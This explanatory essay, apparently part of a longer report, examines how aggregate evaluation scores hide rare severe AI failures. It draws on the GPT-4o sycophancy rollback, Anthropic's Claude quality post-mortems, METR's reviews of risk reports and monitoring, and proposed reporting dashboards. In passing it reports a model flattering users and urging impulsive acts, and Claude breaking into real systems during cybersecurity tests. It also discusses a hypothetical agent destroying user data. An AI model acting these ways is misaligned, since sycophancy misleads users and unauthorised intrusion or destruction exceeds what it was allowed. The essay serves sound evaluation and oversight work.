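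Logs can be incomplete or wrong. In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research used AI models to help them read transcripts from a security incident at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from a single week, and that more than 7% contained incorrect tool outputs.

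Failures this rare are hard to find, and it is also hard to measure how many of them a judge misses. Checking 100 random runs that the judge did not flag would almost never turn up a missed case. Testing the judge on B's five known cases isn't enough either, because a judge that misses 45% of such failures would still catch all five about one time in 20.

Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could routinely slip known cases into radiologists' work to measure how many they miss. Evaluators could likewise plant transcripts of known severe failures among the ordinary ones. If a judge or a person found all of 60 varied planted cases, they would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar failures. The miss rate would remain unknown for any kind of failure that nobody had thought to plant.

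## Cases in which the numbers and the individual evidence disagreed

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have each described real decisions in which summaries conflicted with individual cases. These decisions show how organizations handle such conflicts, but they are only indirect evidence about catastrophic failures because most of the faults concerned a model's manners or the quality of its code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

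On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what staff knew before the launch.

OpenAI had scores from offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. It also had results from safety tests that could block a launch, though these dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users had tried the new model while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. Experienced model designers had also spent time talking to the model, a practice known inside the company as "vibe checks".

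The update's offline scores generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for a while, but it was not an explicit part of the expert testing. OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and a few people's impressions, and it launched the update.

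The release was complete on Friday, April 25. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and had not yet added its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The good scores measured other things, so they could all have been correct. The failure came as much from a missing measure as from a misreading of the existing ones, and an auditor who had studied every number on the dashboard would not have found the fault there.

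The A/B test may have favored the faulty model, because people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to increase. Training therefore rewarded the model partly for the same kind of approval that the A/B test later measured, so a good test result was much less informative. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

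The episode partly supports the claim that reading cases reveals what a summary leaves out. People who talked to the model noticed something wrong that didn't show up in the scores, but they didn't identify what it was. The episode is weaker evidence that summaries make people check less, because OpenAI's testers did check and the decision-makers knew about their doubts. The decision-makers followed the numbers anyway, which is closer to a commission error.

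OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which should catch a repeat of the same fault. The company committed to blocking launches based on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests and similar metrics look good, a rule meant for faults that nobody has thought to measure. But the published rule sets no threshold, so OpenAI still has to decide how many testers must raise concerns before it blocks a launch.

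### Two post-mortems at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

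Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported the dates of two of the problems. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew in the last week. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. A week later, Anthropic was still adding to the list of affected models, according to the incident log *Model output quality* (2025).

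Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline. In a passage quoted in another post by Willison (2025), the company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, so a run can go wrong in the middle and still pass. One of the bugs was also intermittent, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

A test can easily miss a rare fault. A bug that affects 1% of requests and ruins half of those would lower a model's pass rate from 90% to 89.55%. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the pass rate is about 0.95 percentage points, about twice the drop.

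Reading the bad conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could open conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The argument against dashboards depends on auditors being able to read individual cases, and here the people who needed to read them had trouble getting access.

Each complaint that prompted the investigation was individual evidence, from someone who had seen a bad answer. But Anthropic acted when a summary of the complaints, their frequency, rose. A single complaint in early August could not have shown whether Claude had got worse or one person had been unlucky.

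In April 2026 Anthropic published a second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Over the previous month, users had complained about Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software. The company traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Tests before release | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower scores, much shorter waits | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent |
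| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews and automated tests | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | No decline over several weeks | A broader set of evaluations |

The evaluations had shown that the first change slightly reduced quality, so it was hardly a failure of measurement. Anthropic had accepted the loss in return for speed, but users turned out to prefer higher quality at lower speed, which no pass rate could have shown.

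The second change contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it kept clearing it at every turn. Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it was doing what it was doing, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, as ordinary benchmark runs probably don't, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

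The third change supports the use of summaries. Anthropic had told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change immediately.

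A person reading transcripts would struggle to notice a decline that small. If a model normally passes 80% of its tasks, a drop of three percentage points is statistically significant at the usual threshold only with about 1,400 independent tasks before the change and as many after it. The drop may have been chance, since engineers who run enough evaluations will eventually see a score fall, but the matching result in two models makes that less likely.

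Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The company says that users who sent reports or posted specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix them. It then promised to run broader evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use exactly the version that customers get.

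### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside evaluator often sees only the cases that the developer chooses to share. In 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with the main conclusion each time, but for different reasons, which the rating does not show.

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to unpublished passages and its own measurements of the model. It agreed with the report partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a far larger test than any benchmark, but it reveals only the incidents that people notice and report.

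In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. In a small survey, a single answer can determine whether the result is unanimous, and nobody could have spotted this mistake from the total alone.

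METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its summary of the survey gave readers little reason to believe it.

The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". The company had also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. A reassuring rating can therefore remain in place for a long time while a safeguard has a gap.

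For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples the public version left out. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because they judged the models' capabilities to be limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they were not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

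These positions are consistent because the rating combines several judgments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims, some about what the models can do and others about whether safeguards would limit the harm. Weak monitoring undermines the claims about safeguards, but the overall rating may stay the same as long as the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reassurance will weaken as models improve, and the monitoring won't improve on its own.

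*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but it doesn't explain why METR thought the risk was low, which is what matters for judging the next model.

METR's readers have a similar problem with evidence they cannot see. For its November reviews, METR had much wider access, including to a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.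 Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

While preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic also found an incident that it had missed in its own search for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The score for such a test normally records whether the model reached its target, so a real break-in could look like an ordinary success.

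Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched transcripts for such incidents. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts had overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, searched it and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

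The four incidents were spread among 481 million transcripts, so an auditor who read a million at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Only a targeted search could realistically have found them. The first search failed because it covered too little, and reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have helped. Finding all four known incidents again is a weak test of the larger search, because four cases are too few to show how much it misses.

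### The deaths of Harold Shipman's patients

Reading individual cases can also wrongly reassure people. Thomas's *Could maths have caught Shipman?* recounts the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor in northern England who was imprisoned for life for 15 murders and probably killed more than 200 patients. In March 1998 another local doctor told the coroner that Shipman's patients were dying at an unusually high rate. Police opened an inquiry, and a medical adviser read some of the patients' records and saw no cause for alarm. The police closed the inquiry, and Shipman killed again before his arrest that September.

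A rough comparison of death numbers had raised concern about Harold Shipman's patients, but investigators dismissed it after reviewing individual records. Most of the patients who died were older, and the records gave a plausible explanation for each death. Shipman had written the records himself and had falsified some of them. Auditors of AI models face a similar problem when they rely on a model's own account of what it did.

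The public inquiry into the murders committed by the British doctor Harold Shipman commissioned a study of whether routine statistics could have detected him. Researchers at Imperial College London used the cumulative sum chart, a method from industrial quality control. For each doctor, the chart keeps a running total of the difference between the actual number of deaths and the number expected for patients of that kind. It signals an alarm if the total passes a set level.

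The running total matters because one year can look normal. Suppose a doctor would be expected to have ten patient deaths a year but has 14. About one doctor in seven would have a year at least that bad by chance alone. After nine years at the same rate, there would be 126 deaths where 90 were expected, and the probability of a total at least that high by chance is well under one in a thousand.

The study covered 1,009 family doctors. Between 1993 and 1999, 12 of them, including Shipman, had death rates high enough to trigger an alarm. A doctor who looks after a nursing home will also have many deaths, so someone still has to examine the individual deaths after an alarm. And a doctor who murdered one patient every few years would probably never trigger one. The inquiry wanted closer scrutiny of individual deaths and also proposed that the health service seriously consider monitoring death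 rates.

A forged will, rather than statistics, led to Shipman's arrest. The study came afterward and shows only that someone could have found the pattern earlier by adding up the available information.

Some failures of AI models are visible in aggregate numbers but not in individual decisions. A model that screens loan applications might reject 8% of women and 5% of equally qualified men, and give a sensible-looking reason each time. An auditor could read hundreds of its decisions without objecting to any. With 2,000 applications from each group, the gap is almost four times its standard error, and a table of rejection rates by gender would show it.

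### Hindsight and selection

All these stories became public because something went wrong or an evaluator looked closely. Companies seldom publish post-mortems about launches that went well despite their testers' doubts, so warnings from individual cases look more reliable than they are.

Imagine 1,000 updates, of which 50 have a serious hidden fault. The testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Of their 230 warnings, 40 are about faulty updates and 190 are about sound ones, so about 17% are correct. But if the company releases everything and writes a post-mortem for each faulty update, readers will see 50 post-mortems, 40 of them about updates the testers had correctly warned about.

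Canceling every update that worried someone would block 190 sound updates to stop 40 faulty ones. Testing for another week whenever someone was worried would only delay the sound updates, and could easily be worthwhile. To choose between such rules for GPT-4o, we would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about other updates. OpenAI had released five major updates since May 2024, and its account describes the testers' reaction to only one.

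Hindsight also makes old warnings seem clearer. OpenAI wrote that its testers had been "hinting at something important", but it published that account four days after it began the rollback, when everyone knew that the problem was sycophancy. Before the launch, the same comments were vague remarks about how the model felt to use. Anthropic's early complaints look obvious now for the same reason, though similar complaints presumably arrive in months when nothing is wrong.

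Control over publication also limits what readers see. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers cannot know how many critical reviews a developer might have blocked.

The study of Shipman's patients is less affected by selection bias than the post-mortems are, because it included about a thousand other doctors and so gives some idea of how many false alarms to expect. An AI company could collect similar evidence by recording its testers' verdicts before every launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards, even when the launch went well.

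## Ways to report results that keep rare failures visible

If model B's developer had published the result of every run, any reader could have looked for the five that destroyed data. Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2023 that AI researchers should release results for each test item as well as totals. Later proposals include standard forms that describe how evaluators ran a test, and dashboards that let readers click from a total to the cases behind it.

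### Publishing every result

Item-level results show individual failures that are lost in an average. Outsiders can use these results to weight failures by severity, calculate a tail measure that the developer left out, or check whether two models fail on the same tasks.

These reporting methods can restore only information that someone recorded. If B's developer published just a pass or fail for each run, readers would also need the logs to learn that data had been destroyed.

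Some infrastructure for this already exists. Every Eval Ever, a shared repository that Reuel and colleagues use for Evaluation Cards, accepts item-level results as well as totals and converts output from several common testing programs into one format. Government evaluators have also worked on searching logs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from CAISI, the AI center at NIST, describes shared guidance on building and validating search tools, as well as an open-source search tool called Inspect Scout. These tools help people who have the logs, but other readers still depend on what the evaluator chooses to publish.

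### Forms that describe the test

Evaluation Cards are meant to show readers what each score refers to. They give it a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite score, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can follow the path and learn that this is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500.

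Breaking down a pass rate by type of task may not reveal severe failures. Suppose a model passes 99% of 10,000 tasks. If 500 of those tasks involve deleting files, and the model fails five of them by destroying data, its pass rate on file deletion is also 99%. The breakdown would show how severe those five failures were only if one of the scoring rules measured severity.

The cards also show which settings and documentation are missing, who reported a score, and whether other reports agree with it. When Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to public results, they found the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The great majority of scores have been reported by only one party, and this disagreement is a reason to be wary of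 them, though people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, deal with a later step, in which a reader decides how much an audit proves. They ask auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations, and to report six kinds of context:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
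- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

A report of "no severe failures found" is much more reassuring from a team that spent a month with full logs than from one that spent two days sending prompts to a finished product.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Going by the individual scores, 13 reports gave no information about access and 17 gave none about selection or payment. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks on review by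 saying that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, draft guidance that the agency published in January 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

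NIST's draft includes a practice titled "Report Qualified Claims", according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). For B, a qualified claim might be that it passed 99% of 10,000 file tasks and destroyed data in five. The Box Commons also asks NIST to consider readers without technical training, because evaluation results increasingly inform insurance and regulatory decisions.

Other official guidance builds on the draft. The NAAIMES document does not cover tests of AI agents and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, extends similar principles to evaluations that are not automated.

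### Dashboards that lead from a total to its cases

A form can describe a test thoroughly without showing any failures. In *Spatial Action Review*, Mohinta and Cardona (2026) built a dashboard that takes readers to the failures they would otherwise be most likely to miss. It covers a model that answers a multiple-choice question about each electron microscope image of cells and separately marks every mitochondrion, a structure that supplies the cell with energy. A scientist may read only the answer, while other software uses the marks.

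A correct answer can therefore hide bad marks, which Mohinta and Cardona call a silent failure. They counted the marks as reliable if they covered at least half of the mitochondria in the image. The dashboard sorts the 541 results like this:

| | Marks reliable | Marks unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 124 | 148 |
| Answer wrong | 107 | 162 |

Someone who checked only the answers would have approved 272 images, but the model's marks were unreliable in 148 of them. Clicking on the cell that counts those 148 images opens them in a queue, each with the model's marks and the true positions. The reviewer then accepts the marks, asks an expert to look, holds the image for a stricter check, or flags it for changes to the model. The software logs the decision and the threshold in force at the time.

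Showing counts next to percentages lets reviewers see where most failures occur. The silent failure rate was highest on questions about whether mitochondria were present, at up to 73.7% in one dataset, but there were only 42 such questions in all. Questions about location had lower rates but produced 101 of the 148 silent failures. A reviewer who saw only percentages would have started with the questions about presence.

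The dashboard also shows differences between models with the same accuracy score. In another set of 753 images, two versions of the model both answered 50.6% of the questions correctly, but one failed silently on 38.1% of images and the other on 29.7%.

The same design would suit model B. If B destroyed data on its way to a correct final answer, the run would get its own cell instead of being counted as one of 9,900 passes. This requires checking for harm separately from success. Mohinta and Cardona could do so because experts had already marked the mitochondria. For B, a program could compare the files before and after each run.

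Good performance on most cases can also hide bad performance on a subgroup. *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches for subgroups, defined by one or two features, on which a model does unusually badly. The tool draws each subgroup as a circle, darker for worse performance and larger for more cases.

Suppose 100 of B's runs involved folder names with an ampersand, and all five severe failures were among them. If B's trivial failures were spread evenly across all runs, B would fail about 6% of those 100 runs and about 1% of the rest. A search like this could find the difference, provided the data included whether each folder name contained an ampersand.

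However, the tool also has a slider that hides subgroups below a chosen size, which several users considered one of its most useful features. Setting it to 200 would hide the ampersand runs. One user said, "My eye was immediately drawn to underperforming slices with a large sample size." Focusing on large subgroups makes sense for someone trying to raise a model's average score, but an auditor looking for rare disasters may need to start with the small ones.

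Some people want the individual rows even when they have a summary. For *Untidy Data* (2021), Bartram, Correll and Tory interviewed 12 people who used data at work but were not professional analysts. Many kept an untouched master table and analyzed a copy, so that they could trace a result back to its source. One said it was easier to feel comfortable with results that could be cross-checked against the formulas. Feeling comfortable with a result does not make it right, but people who kept the source data could check it.

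They also wrote information into their tables that a chart would lose. One highlighted the entire row when it had a major problem. Another left a cell blank if there were no customers of a certain type, but entered a placeholder if the data had failed to load. A safety dashboard also needs to distinguish zero from missing data, because "0 severe failures" and "nobody checked" can look identical. A column for testers' comments would also help with rules like OpenAI's on qualitative warnings, since a vague worry is easier to consider if someone has written it next to the run that caused it.

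### A different dashboard for models A and B

The original dashboard showed only a pass rate and a rank. The version below assumes that each run was a different task and that a program compared the files before and after every run. The evaluators tested that program by planting 60 varied examples of destroyed data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs that destroyed data | 0 | 5 |
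| Plausible rate, at 95% confidence | Up to 3 in 10,000 | 1.6 to 11.7 in 10,000 |
| All failed runs | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Failed runs that a person read | 200 | 100 |
| Passed runs that a person read, chosen at random | 300 | 300 |
| Planted examples the program caught | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The upper bound for A shows that a count of zero doesn't prove safety, and the rows about checking show how far to trust that bound. Without the program, the evaluators would know only that nobody had found destroyed data in A's 200 failures and 300 of its passes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the other passes could involve destroyed data, so the upper bound for A would be about 100 in 10,000 instead of 3.

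Below the table, the dashboard would list each severe failure, with a link to its log. Here is an invented list for B:

| Run | Task | Folder | What B destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Merge two folders | R&D invoices | The newer folder |
| 2,318 | Free up disk space | Q&A archive | The only backup |
| 5,077 | Rename a folder | Smith & Sons | Everything in it |
| 6,640 | Remove duplicate photos | Cats & dogs | Both copies |
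| 9,153 | Move records to a new drive | X-ray & MRI | Files not yet copied |

All five folder names contain an ampersand. If only 1% of runs involved such names, the chance of a coincidence would be one in ten billion. Readers can find this clue to the cause only if they see the list of names as well as the count. They can then check their own folders for ampersands before giving B access.

The list could also make readers too worried about B. In the gambling experiments by Hertwig and colleagues, students who read the odds acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. Five vivid descriptions might have a stronger effect. Showing the rate directly above the list may help, though nobody has tested this layout.

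### What detailed reporting costs

The most obvious drawback is the time required. At five minutes per run, reading the 900 runs in the new dashboard would take 75 hours. Filling in forms also takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier ones. They address this by filling in the cards automatically from existing sources and accepting partly completed ones.

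Reports can also show readers too much. When people estimated apartment prices, extra figures about how a model worked seemed to distract them from an odd layout. Evaluation Cards have separate views for researchers and policy readers, and one of the people Bartram and colleagues interviewed made different versions of a spreadsheet for a vice president and for lawyers. Tailoring reports this way is reasonable, but the shortest version usually goes to the person who makes the decision. Every version should therefore include the number of runs that destroyed data, even if it leaves out the list of those runs.

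Privacy is a bigger problem for logs from real use than for invented test tasks. Three people withdrew from the spreadsheet study after their interviews because of concerns about sensitive data. Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which protects people but can remove the clue that explains a failure. If B's developer had redacted the folder names, nobody could have noticed the ampersands in them.

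Publishing test items can also spoil the test, because the items may end up in a model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language model benchmarks, recommends that researchers analyze errors and also prepare for this problem, known as contamination. These aims can conflict, because the test items whose errors are most informative to publish are also the most valuable to keep secret.

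Suppose B's developer trained it to handle only the five published tasks. B would then complete the same 10,000 tasks without destroying anything, and the upper bound on its failure rate would fall to 3 in 10,000. Its true rate on new tasks might still be 5 in 10,000, and a fresh test of the same size would then find no destructive failures less than 1% of the time. Evaluators could publish severe failures and then replace those tasks, or they could keep the whole test secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that takes the second approach, testing models on data they have not seen before. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the test, but it also makes the grading harder for outsiders to check.

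Developers can also improve the new numbers without making a model safer. Staufer and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to game audits. A company could game every row of the new dashboard. Adding 90,000 easy tasks without file access would lower A's upper bound from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000. Someone could also skim 300 transcripts and report having read them, or decide that overwriting a folder does not count as destroying it.

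Even a small change in the definition of failure can affect the reported rate. When Mohinta and Cardona required the marks to cover 70% of mitochondria instead of half, the same model's silent failure rate rose from 27.4% to 37.9%. Evaluators can limit gaming of definitions by defining severe failures before the test and counting only runs in which the model had a chance to cause the harm.

### Whether auditors reach better conclusions

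Most of these proposals have had little testing on people, and most of that testing did not measure whether anyone's conclusions were correct.

| Proposal | People involved | What the researchers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists | Opinions about what reports need |
| Audit Cards | 10 experts | Opinions about reporting |
| Spatial Action Review | None | Nothing from users |
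| Visual Auditor | 4 data scientists and engineers | Comments and ratings |
| Set visualizations | 8 students | Correct answers and ratings of effort |

Users of Visual Auditor rated it 6.75 out of 7 for helping them understand a model's bias and 5.5 for ease of use. High ratings like these are weak evidence that people understood the model. The data scientists in the study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues were also confident they understood their charts, yet missed most of the problems.

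*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* comes closest to testing accuracy. It introduces a tool that takes the objects several models detected in images and groups them by which models agreed. Clicking a group shows the images. Eight computer science students used this tool and a standard one to answer five questions about four models, with five minutes for each.

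The eight participants gave 35 correct answers out of 40 with the new tool and 26 with the standard one. The improvement was largest when they had to find a pattern in one model's false detections. All eight found it with the new tool, but only four did with the standard one. An auditor looking for a common cause of B's failures would face a similar task.

The result is promising but fragile. The reported p-value of 0.004 treats the 40 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only eight people. Two of the researchers decided which answers were correct, and they had planned the study's size using a power calculation they later found was wrong. The students also only had to find things in the data, not decide which model was safe to use.

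A test of the new dashboard for A and B would have to score such decisions against known failure rates. It should also include pairs in which the model with the higher pass rate is safer. Otherwise, a dashboard that made auditors suspicious of every high score would appear to work.
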